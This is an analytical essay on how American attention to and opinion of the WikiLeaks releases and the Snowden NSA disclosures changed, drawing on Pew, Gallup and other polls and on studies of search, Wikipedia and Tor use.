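The diplomatic cables drew more attention than the war logs. Pew Research Center's *Taxes, Debt and Leaks Dominate the Week* (2010) reports that they accounted for 16% of news coverage from November 29 to December 5, second only to the economy. In that week's survey, 30% of respondents said they followed the release very closely, but only 7% named it as their top story. Tension between North and South Korea received an eighth as much coverage, yet 35% followed it very closely and 16% named it their top story.

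A week later, 18% were following WikiLeaks very closely, down from 30%. Nobody could have followed the cables before they appeared, so the baseline can be set at zero. Assuming a constant rate of decline, the half-life of attention was 0.693 ÷ ln(30 ÷ 18), or about 1.4 weeks.

This estimate also has problems. Pew first asked about the release of the documents and then about "WikiLeaks and the arrest of its founder," Julian Assange, which is not quite the same story. Interest in the economy fell by a quarter that same week, from 52% to 39%. If interest in the cables would have fallen by a quarter anyway, to 22.5%, only the further drop to 18% is specific to the cables, and the half-life becomes about three weeks, which is still short.

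None of the WikiLeaks releases was among the 16 stories that Americans followed most closely in 2010, the lowest at 36% (Pew Research Center, 2010). Bloggers, a small group, remained interested. WikiLeaks still accounted for 35% of the news links they shared in the week before Christmas, according to Adweek's *New Media Index*.

### Opinion of the Afghan war

Gallup found that approval of Obama's handling of the war fell from 48% in February 2010 to 36% in early August, just after the logs came out. But a TIPP poll for the *Christian Science Monitor* suggested that the leak had almost no effect on opinion. Rediff's *No WikiLeaks impact on US public opinion* (2010) reports that 79% of people at least somewhat familiar with the leak said it had not changed their support for the war.

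Both results can be right, because Gallup's comparison covers about six months, nearly all before the leak, and two readings cannot show how much of the drop came in the last week. Support for Obama's expanded war effort also fell in polls by the Associated Press and the research firm GfK, from 46% in March to 38% in August, and only 19% expected the situation to improve over the next year.

There was other bad news in those months. Obama was sending 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan, where he had just replaced his commander and where July was the deadliest month yet for American forces. Unemployment was 9.5%. McHugh, in the conservative magazine *The New American*, quoted *USA Today* as reporting that approval of Obama's handling of Iraq had also reached a record low. The July logs were not about Iraq, so some of the drop probably reflected broader dissatisfaction with the president.

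Another difference between the two polls is that Gallup asked about Obama's performance, while TIPP asked about support for the war. People could easily back the war and disapprove of the president. In the TIPP poll, 57% rejected any deadline for withdrawal, but only 27% thought the administration had laid out clear goals. Among Republicans, 73% wanted troops to stay until conditions allowed them to leave, whereas Obama had promised to start bringing them home in July 2011.

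The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are not very good at knowing what changed their minds. Someone who had turned against the war in May could also truthfully answer that the logs made no difference. The other 21% reported a change or gave no clear answer. If 73% of the public knew of the leak, as in Pew's survey, then up to 15% of the public could have changed their view, enough to move a national poll by several points. Among Democrats, 12% said the leak had reduced their support, while 87% were unfamiliar with it or said it had no effect.

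The logs may therefore have slightly reduced support for the war, mostly among Democrats, but that support had begun to fall well before the leak. They didn't produce a majority for quick withdrawal. Even Democrats were more likely to want withdrawal only when conditions allowed (44%) than immediately (39%).

### The turn against WikiLeaks

Opinion of the leaks themselves changed much more between August and December. Comparing the polls takes some care because pollsters did not always ask the same people.

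| Poll | Who answered | Harms the public interest (%) | Serves it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 29–August 1, Afghan logs | 758 who had heard of the release | 47 | 42 |
| Pew, December 2–5, cables | 779 who followed the story at least slightly | 60 | 31 |
| Pew, December 2–5, cables | All 1,003 adults | 53 | 29 |
| ABC/*Post*, December 9–12, cables | All 1,001 adults | 68 | 20 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which leave out people who knew nothing about the story. The share seeing harm rose by 13 points, about twice the margin of error for such a change. Pew Research Center's *Most Say WikiLeaks Release Harms Public Interest* (2010) states clearly that the 60% applies only to those following the story, but Khan's CBS News article, *Pew Survey*, presented it as the view of everyone surveyed. Among all adults, the share was 53%. The people who weren't following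 the story mostly had no firm view, and arithmetic suggests that only about three in ten of them saw harm.

Langer Research's *WikiLeaks* (2010) compares that 53% with the ABC News/*Washington Post* poll and finds a rise of 15 points in a week. Sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The two questions were nearly identical, so wording is unlikely to explain much of it either, though the questions asked before them may.

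Some of the change was probably real. British police had arrested Assange on December 7 over Swedish allegations of rape and sexual coercion, which Langer Research thought could not have helped his image. WikiLeaks had also just published a cable listing sites around the world that the United States considered vital to its security, which made the harm easier to imagine.

In the same poll, 59% wanted the United States to arrest Assange and charge him with a crime for releasing the cables, while 29% said it was not a criminal matter. Among adults over 65, 70% favored charges, compared with 45% of young adults.

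Republicans, who would come to view WikiLeaks more kindly after 2016, moved furthest against it in 2010. Among those who knew of the Afghan logs, 52% of Republicans, 44% of Democrats and 46% of independents thought the leak did harm. For the cables, the figures were 75%, 53% and 57%. The Republican rise of 23 points is too large to be chance, but the Democratic rise of 9 points could be. The gap between the parties grew from 8 points to 22, which looks like partisan sorting, but the samples are so small that this growth is within the margin of error. The division is more likely to be real because 74% of Republicans supported prosecuting Assange, compared with 51% of Democrats. Majorities of both parties thought the cables did harm, so the parties were divided over how strongly to condemn WikiLeaks.

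People judged the press less harshly, even though newspapers had published much of the material. Of those following the cables story, 38% thought news organizations had gone too far, 39% thought they had struck the right balance, and 14% thought they had held back too much.

Wording still mattered a great deal. At the end of July, when Pew found opinion of the Afghan leak almost evenly split, 67% of likely voters in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2010) said that media outlets hurt national security when they release secret documents about the war, and only 19% said that they provide a public service. Likely voters are older than the general public, and older people were more critical of the leak in Pew's survey. But Rasmussen also asked about harm to "national security," while Pew asked about the "public interest." Anyone who compared Rasmussen's July figure with the ABC/*Post* figure for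 December would conclude that opinion had not changed.

### Old news, no pictures, no scandal

The Afghan logs had a small effect, perhaps because they contained little that people did not already know. Obama said the documents raised no issues that were not already part of the public debate, and Senator John Kerry, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said much the same. Both had an interest in playing the logs down. The files contained striking claims, including reports that Pakistan's intelligence service was helping the Taliban, but they mainly described a war that was going badly, and many Americans already thought it was.

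That explains why opinion held steady better than it explains why attention faded. The press lost interest in the logs before the public did. People who find a story stale usually complain that it gets too much coverage, but in Pew's survey just after the release, 41% thought the leak had received too little coverage and only 15% too much. At a similar stage of the Abu Ghraib story, 17% had said too little and 36% too much.

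The logs also did not convince most people that they had been misled. In Pew Research Center's *News Interest Index September 30-October 3, 2010 Omnibus Final Topline* (2010), 38% thought news reports showed the situation in Afghanistan about as it really was, 26% thought the reports made it seem better than it was, and 21% thought they made it seem worse.

The lack of pictures probably mattered too. The same survey asked about five American soldiers charged with the premeditated murder of Afghan civilians. The crimes were graver than most of what the Abu Ghraib photographs showed, but nobody had yet published photographs of the killings. Only 15% of adults had heard a lot about the case, and 40% had heard nothing. The reports about Guantánamo had shown that pictures are not essential, but that story had been running for years, while the Afghan logs were major news for about a week.

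The cables, by contrast, received heavy coverage, and opinion turned against the people who released them. They described planning for a collapse of North Korea, bargaining with other governments over Guantánamo prisoners, and diplomats' unflattering opinions of foreign leaders. On CNN the commentator David Gergen said "there's no scandal here," since nothing in the cables showed the government lying to Americans. People who are asked whether a leak serves or harms the public interest have to weigh what they learned against the damage done, and the cables had shown them little wrongdoing. The public later divided more evenly over Snowden, whose documents described surveillance of Americans.

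However, the subject of the cables cannot explain why the share seeing harm rose again within a week, because the documents were still about diplomacy. By then much of the coverage was about Assange, and politicians of both parties opposed WikiLeaks. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had called Assange a "high tech terrorist," and Obama's Justice Department was investigating WikiLeaks. In Zaller's account, people who follow the news most closely should be the first to pick up a message that both parties share.

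Pew's August survey gives some support to this. Among people who had heard a lot about the Afghan logs, 53% saw harm, compared with 40% of those who had heard a little. The share who saw a benefit was 42% in both groups. Older people were more critical and probably more likely to follow the news, which may explain some of the difference. But if learning more about the logs had persuaded people to support the leak, support should have been higher in the better-informed group, and it was not.

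## Attention to the Snowden disclosures and changes in online behavior, 2013 to 2015

The first Snowden stories drew about as much attention as the WikiLeaks cables and less than the Abu Ghraib photographs. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) covers a poll of 1,004 adults taken from June 6 to 9, in which 27% were following the news about Verizon's phone records very closely and 35% not at all closely. For the reports on email and internet monitoring, the figures were 26% and 33%. Interviewing began a day after the first story and ended as Snowden came forward, so most respondents had not yet heard his name.

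Young adults paid the least attention. Only 12% of those under 30 followed the phone-records story very closely and 56% did not follow it at all closely, while 33% of people aged 50 and over followed it very closely. Yet young adults were the most likely to put privacy ahead of investigating terrorism. Republicans and Republican leaners were more attentive (32%) than Democrats and Democratic leaners (24%), perhaps because the president was a Democrat, though the gap is not much larger than chance could produce. People who found the phone tracking unacceptable followed the story more closely (31%) than people who found it acceptable (21%).

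Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* describes a massive spike in Google searches about the agency, which soon began to tail off. Google measures search interest on a scale where the busiest point in a period is 100. By about April 2014, interest was at 19, roughly twice its level before the leak. If the spike was the 100, about a tenth of the increase remained after ten months (about 10 points out of 90), which fits Downs's idea that attention settles a little above where it began. But people searching for "NSA" could have been looking for information about surveillance, Snowden's whereabouts or a job at the agency.

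### Preibusch's study of web behavior

Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) separates interest in Snowden from interest in surveillance and in privacy. It uses records of online behavior because surveys taken months apart miss short-lived reactions and people do not always describe their own behavior accurately.

The search data covered all English-language U.S. users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Preibusch also counted visits to Microsoft's privacy statement and to Wikipedia articles, and estimated the number of Americans using Tor, a system that hides people's location and browsing by routing their traffic through several relays. Figures for other websites came from users who had agreed to share their browsing history, and another sample showed how many people opened the privacy settings in Internet Explorer. To track media coverage, Preibusch counted new web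 pages that mentioned Snowden, PRISM or surveillance.

The baseline was the three weeks before June 6, 2013, when the press first reported on PRISM. Preibusch then followed the measures for six weeks to capture the immediate reaction, and for 30 weeks, into January 2014, to see what lasted. Preibusch measured searches as the share of all Bing users who made a given query, so that heavier traffic on Bing would not look like a surge of interest. The table converts the main increases into users per 100,000.

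| Search | Period in 2013 | Extra users per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The royal baby, Prince George | July 22, the day of his birth | 1,500 |
| Golf | The U.S. Open, June 13–16 | 250 |
| "NSA," "surveillance," "government" | June 6 | 20 to 80 |
| "PRISM" | The week from June 6 | 10 |
| Hassan Rouhani, elected president of Iran | June 15 | 4 |
| "Privacy" | The week from June 6 | 3 |

The daily share of Bing users who searched for "NSA" peaked at about 0.4%, as did the share for "Snowden", while more than 2% searched for the royal baby the day after the birth. This suggests that few people wanted to know more about the disclosures. But searches are a poor guide to what people think is important, since someone who had just watched a television report on the NSA might have had nothing left to look up.

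Visits to web pages about privacy rose 4% in the first week, then fell to as much as 13% below their earlier level. Visits to pages about surveillance rose 250%, then declined steadily until they were no different from the baseline by the fifth week. If that decline was roughly even, the half-life of the extra attention was about two weeks, similar to the estimate for the cables. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose 75% at first and were also back to normal by the fifth week.

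Searches for "privacy" jumped later in the year, to 30 users per 100,000 above the baseline in week 19 and 50 above it in week 28, many times the increase in the week of the first PRISM stories. Those weeks coincided with reports that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. Stories about surveillance were also still appearing, so the cause is uncertain. But users may well have found the loss of a familiar setting more personal than news of a secret program, and they could do something about it.

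Public interest faded even though new disclosures and media coverage continued. More new pages mentioned Snowden and surveillance in week six than in week one, and coverage showed no noticeable decline over the 30 weeks. The count of new pages includes sites that hardly anyone reads, so it may overstate how much coverage people saw. With the Afghan logs, by contrast, the press lost interest before the public did.

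### Snowden and the programs he revealed

The public stayed interested in Snowden longer than in the programs. Over the full 30 weeks, only pages about him continued to attract a significantly larger audience than before the leak. Visits to pages about PRISM returned to their original level or below it, and visits to pages about surveillance exceeded theirs only sporadically. Preibusch suggests that people searched repeatedly to find out where Snowden was, but needed to look up surveillance or privacy only once.

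Part of this difference comes from the baseline. Almost nobody had looked up Edward Snowden in May 2013, so even a small audience in December counted as an increase, while the topic of surveillance already had readers. Yet his Wikipedia article lost 80% of its weekly views between the first weeks and the later period, compared with 13% for the articles on privacy and surveillance.

Few people started using tools that would have protected them. The number of Americans using Tor rose only in weeks three to five after the leak, by up to 10%, a gain of at most 15,000 users. Tor's total number of users quadrupled in September 2013, but Preibusch attributes that surge to cybercriminals misusing the network rather than to the leak. Use of Anonymox, a browser add-on that hides a person's internet address, was already growing fast, and the leak made no measurable difference to it. The share of Internet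 Explorer users who opened their privacy settings rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, but this result was borderline and came from a small sample, and some of those users may not have changed any settings.

Visits to Microsoft's privacy statement were an exception, staying above the baseline for all 30 weeks. But they did not rise significantly in the first week, and Preibusch had no comparable figures for 2012 to rule out a seasonal pattern.

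The study's baseline covers only three weeks in May and June, which is too short to show how interest in privacy normally changes over a summer or autumn, so the six-week results are more reliable than the later ones. Bing users may also differ from other people. Preibusch cites evidence that Bing appeals somewhat more to people who care about privacy, in which case even the small increases would overestimate the change among people generally. The people who shared their browsing history were probably less worried about privacy than most. Some of the most alarmed users may have stopped using Microsoft's products, since Microsoft was one of the companies named in the PRISM documents.

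### Avoiding sensitive topics

Other researchers looked for declines in online activity and found larger effects. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) collected weekly Google search data throughout 2013 for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners. About half the terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Others were terms that a group of volunteers thought embarrassing, and the rest were among Google's most popular searches that year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on scales from 1 to 5, including one for how likely the term was to get the searcher into trouble with the American government.

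The basic model was:

Volume<sub>ijt</sub> = β × (Sensitivity<sub>i</sub> × After<sub>t</sub>) + γ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + error

Here *i* is the search term, *j* the country and *t* the week. The γ, θ and δ terms account for differences in popularity between search terms, differences between countries, and anything that affected all searches in a given week. "After" is 0 before the leak and 1 afterwards. β is the extra change in searches for sensitive terms once the disclosures began, so a negative value means that these searches fell relative to searches for other terms.

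β was negative. Terms that raters thought riskier than average fell by 2.1 points across all the countries and by 3.3 points in the United States, on an index that averaged 13. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall fall as roughly 10%. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newsletter, gives 5% for the same study, apparently from an earlier draft. The draft also seems to have had different results abroad. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reported a "small but definite change" in the United States and none in other countries, while the 2015 version found a smaller but significant fall abroad as well. StatsChat called a claim on Twitter that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration."

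The main finding held up in several checks. Marthews and Tucker ran the same analysis on 2012, as if the leak had happened that June, and found no effect, so ordinary seasonal change is unlikely to explain the finding. Allowing for the amount of news about the NSA made no difference. When they used only the five weeks on either side of the leak, the American effect was about as large as for the whole year, −2.0 compared with −2.2 for each step up the rating scale. This suggests that the avoidance did not disappear within weeks, though the five-week estimate is imprecise.

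Google publishes only an index, so nobody can tell how many searches people avoided. The raters also didn't think most of the terms were dangerous. Terms on the government list, which included "agriculture," averaged 1.62 out of 5 for how likely they were to get the searcher in trouble. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, a post introduced by Wittes (2014), Tucker acknowledged many reasons to expect no effect, including limited interest in the story.

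### Penney's Wikipedia study

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) analyzed page views for 48 English Wikipedia articles matched to the government's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. In a separate survey, 415 online workers rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 out of 5.

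Average monthly views fell by 19% after June 2013, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. A simple average cannot separate a sudden fall from a gradual decline that was already under way, so Penney fitted a line to the months before the leak and another to the months after:

Views<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × time + β<sub>2</sub> × after + β<sub>3</sub> × time since the leak + error

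β<sub>1</sub> is the existing monthly trend, β<sub>2</sub> the immediate jump or drop, and β<sub>3</sub> the change in the trend afterwards. With all 48 articles included, views dropped by more than 30% at once and the trend did not change significantly. But the article on Hamas had enormous spikes during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and a trend of 41,421 more views each month became one of 26,092 fewer. Whether the effect looks temporary or lasting therefore depends a good deal on one article.

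English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, so the leak could explain roughly 10 points of the drop. The general decline may also explain some of the return to earlier levels that Preibusch saw on Wikipedia. Penney then compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on subjects such as domestic security agencies and infrastructure. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26%, while views of the infrastructure articles fell by only 2%.

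The domestic security articles are a less convincing comparison. After Penney removed two outliers, their views fell by 19%, not far short of the 26% fall for the terrorism articles. The 19% drop was not statistically significant, but a significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other do not prove that the groups differed. A further correction for correlation between consecutive months widened the gap to 25% against 7%. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have exaggerated the fall for the terrorism articles, if it sent more readers than usual to them just before the leak.

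Penney's analysis became evidence in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent foundation against the NSA. In the *Salzberg Declaration* (2019), the government's statistician argued that the analysis could not show an effect continuing for years after the data ended. Salzberg also objected that nothing tied the drop to the program in the lawsuit rather than to other NSA programs, British surveillance or unrelated events that June. Penney replied in the *Second Penney Declaration* (2019) that Salzberg had relied mainly on looking at graphs, which can mislead, instead of formal tests. The *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) still called the model "deeply flawed." Which NSA program frightened people matters little for public opinion, but the possibility that unrelated events caused the drop is a serious objection.

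Marthews and Tucker wrote in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) that, because of the studies, discussion could move on from whether surveillance has a chilling effect to what to do about it. Penney was more cautious in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), which describes significant gaps in the evidence.

These results are compatible with Preibusch's. Avoiding a search requires neither the effort of installing Tor nor the interest needed to read about privacy, so a person could lose interest in the NSA within a month and still hesitate before typing "dirty bomb." The evidence for some avoidance is fairly good, since two different sources of data support it, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain. People who quietly avoid a topic also put no pressure on the government to change anything.

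### What people told Pew they had changed

A year and a half after the first stories, most Americans had heard at least a little about the surveillance programs. Shelton, Rainie and Madden (2015), in *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, surveyed 475 adults for Pew between November 2014 and January 2015. Of these, 31% had heard a lot about the programs and 56% a little. Among those who had heard of them, 34% had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information from the government, which amounts to 30% of all adults.

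Most of these steps were small. Among people who had heard of the programs, 17% had changed their privacy settings on social media, 15% used social media less, and 14% spoke more in person instead of online or by phone. Thirteen percent avoided certain terms online, and 11% avoided certain search terms. In a separate question about tools, 25% said they used more complex passwords, which do little to stop an agency that gets data from the company that holds it. Only 2% had adopted email encryption, and 2% had used Tor.

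People who had heard a lot about the surveillance programs were more likely to have changed how they used email, search engines or other technology. Adults under 50 were more likely than older people to have tried to hide information (40% compared with 27%). Younger adults, who had followed the first stories least, may have been more willing to act on them, or may have had more accounts and apps to adjust. Republicans and Democrats did not differ noticeably.

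Many people lacked the knowledge to do more. More than half (54%) thought it would be difficult to find tools for more privacy, and 39% did not know what anonymity software such as Tor was. Others saw no need to do more, or forgot about the issue. One respondent who had changed nothing said, "I forget that I might be monitored, to be honest."

The survey probably overstates how much behavior changed because of Snowden. Respondents were asked what they had done in response to the programs, which could lead them to give that reason for changes they might have made anyway. Large thefts of customer data were also in the news at the time, and the respondents belonged to a panel that had already answered questions on privacy. The 2% who had used Tor amount to about eight people in the sample, but would represent some four million adults nationally. According to Marthews and Tucker, Tor had two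 to three million daily users worldwide in early 2014. The gap may be partly due to respondents who tried Tor only once, but eight people are too few for a national estimate.

Writers reported more self-censorship than the general public. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN in which 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Writers have more reason than most people to research sensitive subjects, and worried members may have been more likely to reply.

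### Obama's speech in January 2014

On January 17, 2014, more than seven months after the first story, President Obama announced changes to the NSA's programs. The agency would no longer hold the phone records itself, and searches of them would need a judge's approval. Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) reports that 50% of adults had heard nothing about the proposals, 41% a little, and 8% a lot. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to have heard of them.

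Nextgov's *Poll* (2014) pointed out that Obama had spoken on a Friday morning before a holiday weekend, and Pew finished interviewing that Sunday, so awareness may have grown later. Among those who had heard something about the changes, 73% expected them to make little difference to privacy and 21% expected them to improve it. A majority disapproved of the data collection by then, but people interviewed after the speech were as likely to approve as those interviewed in the two days before it.

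## Approval of NSA surveillance and the parties' change of sides, 2006 to 2015

Americans argued about NSA surveillance under a Republican president more than seven years before Snowden's leaks. On December 16, 2005, *The New York Times* reported that President Bush had authorized the agency to listen without a warrant to some international calls of people in the United States. The story relied on leaks from officials who had no permission to discuss the program.

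Pew Research Center's *Americans Taking Abramoff, Alito and Domestic Spying in Stride* (2006) reports on an early January poll of 1,503 adults, in which 48% thought it generally right for the government to monitor Americans suspected of terrorist ties without a court's permission and 47% thought it generally wrong. Most Republicans (69%) thought it right, while most Democrats (62%) thought it wrong.

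That division was fairly new. In August 2002, Republicans and Democrats had opposed government monitoring of their own calls and emails by similar margins. By January 2006, support had risen 15 points among Republicans, to 37%, and fallen nine points among Democrats, to 18%. This is partisan sorting, but without a poll from between those dates, it is unclear how much of it came before the leak. Concern about civil liberties had not grown. A third of the public worried more that antiterrorism policies restricted civil liberties too much, and 46% worried more that they did too little to protect the country, about the same as in 2004 and 2005.

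Gallup's *Where Do Americans Stand on the Wiretapping Issue?* compared six pollsters' questions from January and February 2006. Support ranged from 47%, when Gallup asked whether "the Bush Administration" had been right, to 56%, when ABC and *The Washington Post* asked whether the NSA's wiretapping was acceptable. Only CBS and *The New York Times* ran an experiment, in which approval was 53% when the question included Bush's reason, that wiretaps were necessary to reduce the threat of terrorism, and 46% when it did not. The two versions also named him differently ("President Bush" with the reason, "George W. Bush" without it), so the reason may not account for the whole seven-point difference.

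In May 2006 *USA Today* revealed that the NSA was also building a database of Americans' phone records. Gallup's *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Government Collecting Phone Records* (2006) found that 43% approved, 51% disapproved, and 62% wanted immediate congressional hearings. But only 35% said they would be concerned to learn that the government had their own records. This poll turned out to be the most useful one to compare with polls taken after Snowden's leaks in 2013.

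### How the parties traded places

In January 2006, 75% of Republicans called the NSA's surveillance acceptable, and 61% of Democrats called it unacceptable. Pew Research Center reported that in June 2013, with Barack Obama in office, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats called it acceptable.

Those two questions described different programs. The 2006 question was about listening to the calls and reading the emails of terrorism suspects without court approval, and the 2013 question was about collecting the call records of millions of Americans under secret court orders. A Democrat who cared mainly about warrants could reject the first program and accept the second, whoever was president, and a Republican who was happy for the NSA to listen to suspects could object to its collecting everyone's records. Support did depend on who was being monitored. The polling blog Mystery Pollster noted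 in 2006 that support for Bush's wiretapping was higher than support for eavesdropping on "ordinary Americans" but lower than support for wiretapping people the government suspected.

Gallup's questions from May 2006 and June 2013 are more closely comparable, because both were about records from phone companies and neither mentioned courts, though the 2013 question added internet companies and "Internet communications." The table shows the results reported in Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) alongside those for three other pairs of questions, in percentages.

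| Question | Republicans, 2006 | Republicans, 2013 | Democrats, 2006 | Democrats, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance is acceptable (different programs) | 75 | 52 | 36 | 64 |
| Approve of collecting phone records (Gallup) | 72 | 32 | 20 | 49 |
| Would feel their privacy had been violated | 28 | 68 | 77 | 53 |
| News media should report secret antiterrorism methods | 26 | 43 | 59 | 45 |

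Republican support fell by 40 points on Gallup's question, where the programs were more alike, and by 23 points on the other question. Democratic support rose by about the same amount on both. If the difference between the programs explained the parties' change of sides, the change should have been smaller on Gallup's question.

The remaining differences in wording are also unlikely to have pushed the parties in opposite directions. In the July 2013 experiment, Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to changes in how the question described a program. The experiment did not compare surveillance of suspects with surveillance of everyone, but Gallup's questions did not make that distinction either.

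The Week's *Americans only care about spying when the other party does it* cites two other explanations from Juliet Lapidos of *The New York Times*. First, Democrats may have been reassured that judges were now involved. Many would have known this from the news even if the pollster did not mention it, so it could explain part of the rise in Democratic approval. Second, Republicans may have seen surveillance as an emergency measure that became less necessary as the attacks of September 11, 2001, receded, though that ought to have made Democrats less supportive too.

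Another possibility is that the parties had different members by 2013. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults calling themselves Republicans fell from 27.8% in 2006 to 23.9% in 2013. Even if all of that loss had been people who approved of the phone-records program, approval among the remaining Republicans would have fallen only from 72% to about 67%.

The change of president is therefore the best explanation for most of the reversal. Frank Newport, in Gallup's *Examining Americans' Attitudes About the NSA Surveillance Program*, suggests that partisans tend to assume a program is all right if their own president is running it. (His post gives lower 2006 figures than Gallup's original report but shows the same reversal.) Overall approval fell only from 43% to 37%, and disapproval rose from 51% to 53%, because the two parties' shifts largely canceled out.

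The question about the news media used the same words in both years and described no particular program. The gap between the parties on that question shrank from 33 points to 2, but they did not change sides. Having their own party in power seems to have affected people's opinion of a program more than their opinion of secrecy in general.

The parties were also less divided in 2013 than in 2006 over whether NSA surveillance was acceptable. The gap was 39 points under Bush and 12 under Obama. The political scientist John Sides, in Good Authority's *Partisanship in Everything* (2013), attributed the small gap to support for the program among leaders of both parties, a pattern Zaller's theory predicts.

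### Approval after Snowden

The first Snowden stories did not quickly turn people against the program. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) found in a June 12–16 poll that 48% approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" and 47% disapproved. The figures were 50% and 44% in July, and 40% and 53% by mid-January 2014. Pew had not asked this question before the leak, so approval could already have fallen by the June poll.

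The June survey had 1,512 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 points. The January survey was almost the same size, so the margin for a change between the two is about 4.1 points. The 8-point fall in approval and the 6-point rise in disapproval both exceed that margin, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

The changes within each party are less certain. Approval fell by 12 points among Democrats (from 58% to 46%), 8 among Republicans (45% to 37%) and 4 among independents (42% to 38%). With samples of that size, the margin of error for a change is roughly 7.5 points for Democrats, 8.5 for Republicans and 6.5 for independents, so only the Democratic fall is clearly larger than chance would produce.

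Some Democrats may have stopped approving of the program because they were unhappy with Obama rather than with the NSA. His approval rating among all adults fell from 49% to 43% between the same two surveys, nearly as much as approval of the program. If people judged the program partly by the president in charge, as the parties' change of sides suggests, his falling popularity would have reduced support for it. This cannot fully explain the decline, because the Republicans who turned against the program had mostly disapproved of Obama already.

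The leaks also gave people new reasons for doubt. In the autumn, news outlets reported that the NSA had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and in December a federal judge ruled that the collection of phone records probably violated the Constitution. People may also have become less convinced that the program worked. In June, 53% thought it had helped prevent terrorist attacks. In a survey that began on October 30, only 39% thought the government's surveillance programs had made the country safer, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Sees U.S. Power Declining as Support for Global Engagement Slips*. But the two questions differ, since a person could think a program had stopped an attack without feeling safer.

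### "Acceptable" and "approve"

In June 2013, 37% of Americans told Gallup that they "approve" of the data collection, compared with the 56% who had called phone tracking "acceptable" in the Pew/*Post* poll. Newport attributed much of the difference to people who disliked the program but could live with it. Another 21% of the public disapproved but told Gallup that such a program could be right in some circumstances. Together, the two groups make up 58%, close to the Pew figure.

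The match is suggestive, but saying a program could be right in some circumstances is weaker than saying this one is acceptable now. Pew's question also ended with the words "to investigate terrorism," so terrorism was the last thing people heard before they answered.

A similar gap had appeared in May 2006, when 63% told ABC and the *Post* that collecting phone records was acceptable and 43% told Gallup that they approved. The difference was 20 points, compared with 19 in 2013. Mystery Pollster found that the ABC/*Post* question in 2006 had followed one about the trade-off between privacy and investigating terrorist threats, and the Pew/*Post* question in 2013 had the same kind of lead-in. The effects of the word "acceptable" and of the question order therefore cannot be separated in either year.

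Many people also had no strong view. iMediaEthics pointed out that in the Pew/*Post* poll, 30% felt strongly that the program was acceptable and 27% felt strongly that it was not. A different question might easily have changed the answers of the rest, who made up more than 40%.

### Civil liberties and protection from terrorism

In July 2013, 47% of people told Pew they worried more that antiterrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% worried more that the policies had not gone far enough to protect the country. It was the first time the civil liberties concern had been more common since Pew began asking in 2004. In October 2010, the figures had been 32% and 47%. *Major opinion shifts, in the US and Congress, on NSA surveillance* (Greenwald 2013) called this a "radical shift" caused by the disclosures, but Greenwald had written many of the first Snowden stories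 and was not a neutral judge of their impact.

A 15-point change is certainly real, but the readings are almost three years apart, and other things could have moved opinion in between. Answers to this question had also fluctuated before. The share more worried about civil liberties fell from 36% in November 2009 to 27% in January 2010, just after a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day. The blog emptywheel later objected to news coverage that treated Snowden as the only explanation for the 2013 result.

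In the Pew/*Post* poll of June 2013, which asked a different question, 62% thought it more important to investigate terrorist threats than to avoid intruding on privacy, nearly the opposite of the July result. That share had hardly changed since January 2006. The two results are compatible, since someone can put investigating terrorism first and still think the government is overdoing it. But together they are a reason not to treat the July result as a new preference for privacy over security.

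Some Americans were suspicious of the NSA's surveillance but still approved of it. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) found that 56% thought federal courts did not set adequate limits on the data collection, and 70% thought the government used the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism. More than a quarter believed the government had listened to their own calls or read their emails, and 40% of that group still approved of the program.

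### Was the leak a public service?

Opinion of the leak appears to have changed sharply in the seven months after June 2013. The table shows responses to Pew's question about whether the leak served or harmed the public interest.

| Survey | Served (%) | Harmed (%) | How Pew asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12–16, 2013 | 49 | 44 | "this classified information"; Snowden not named |
| October 30–November 6, 2013 | 34 | 55 | Snowden named; followed questions on foreign policy and terrorism |
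| January 15–19, 2014 | 45 | 43 | Snowden named; no such series of questions before it |

Drake (2013), in *Snowden leaks seen as harming the public interest*, compared the November result with June's and said the public's view was negative on balance, but did not mention the earlier questions in the November survey. In a footnote to its January report, Pew Research Center said that the November question had been asked in a different context.

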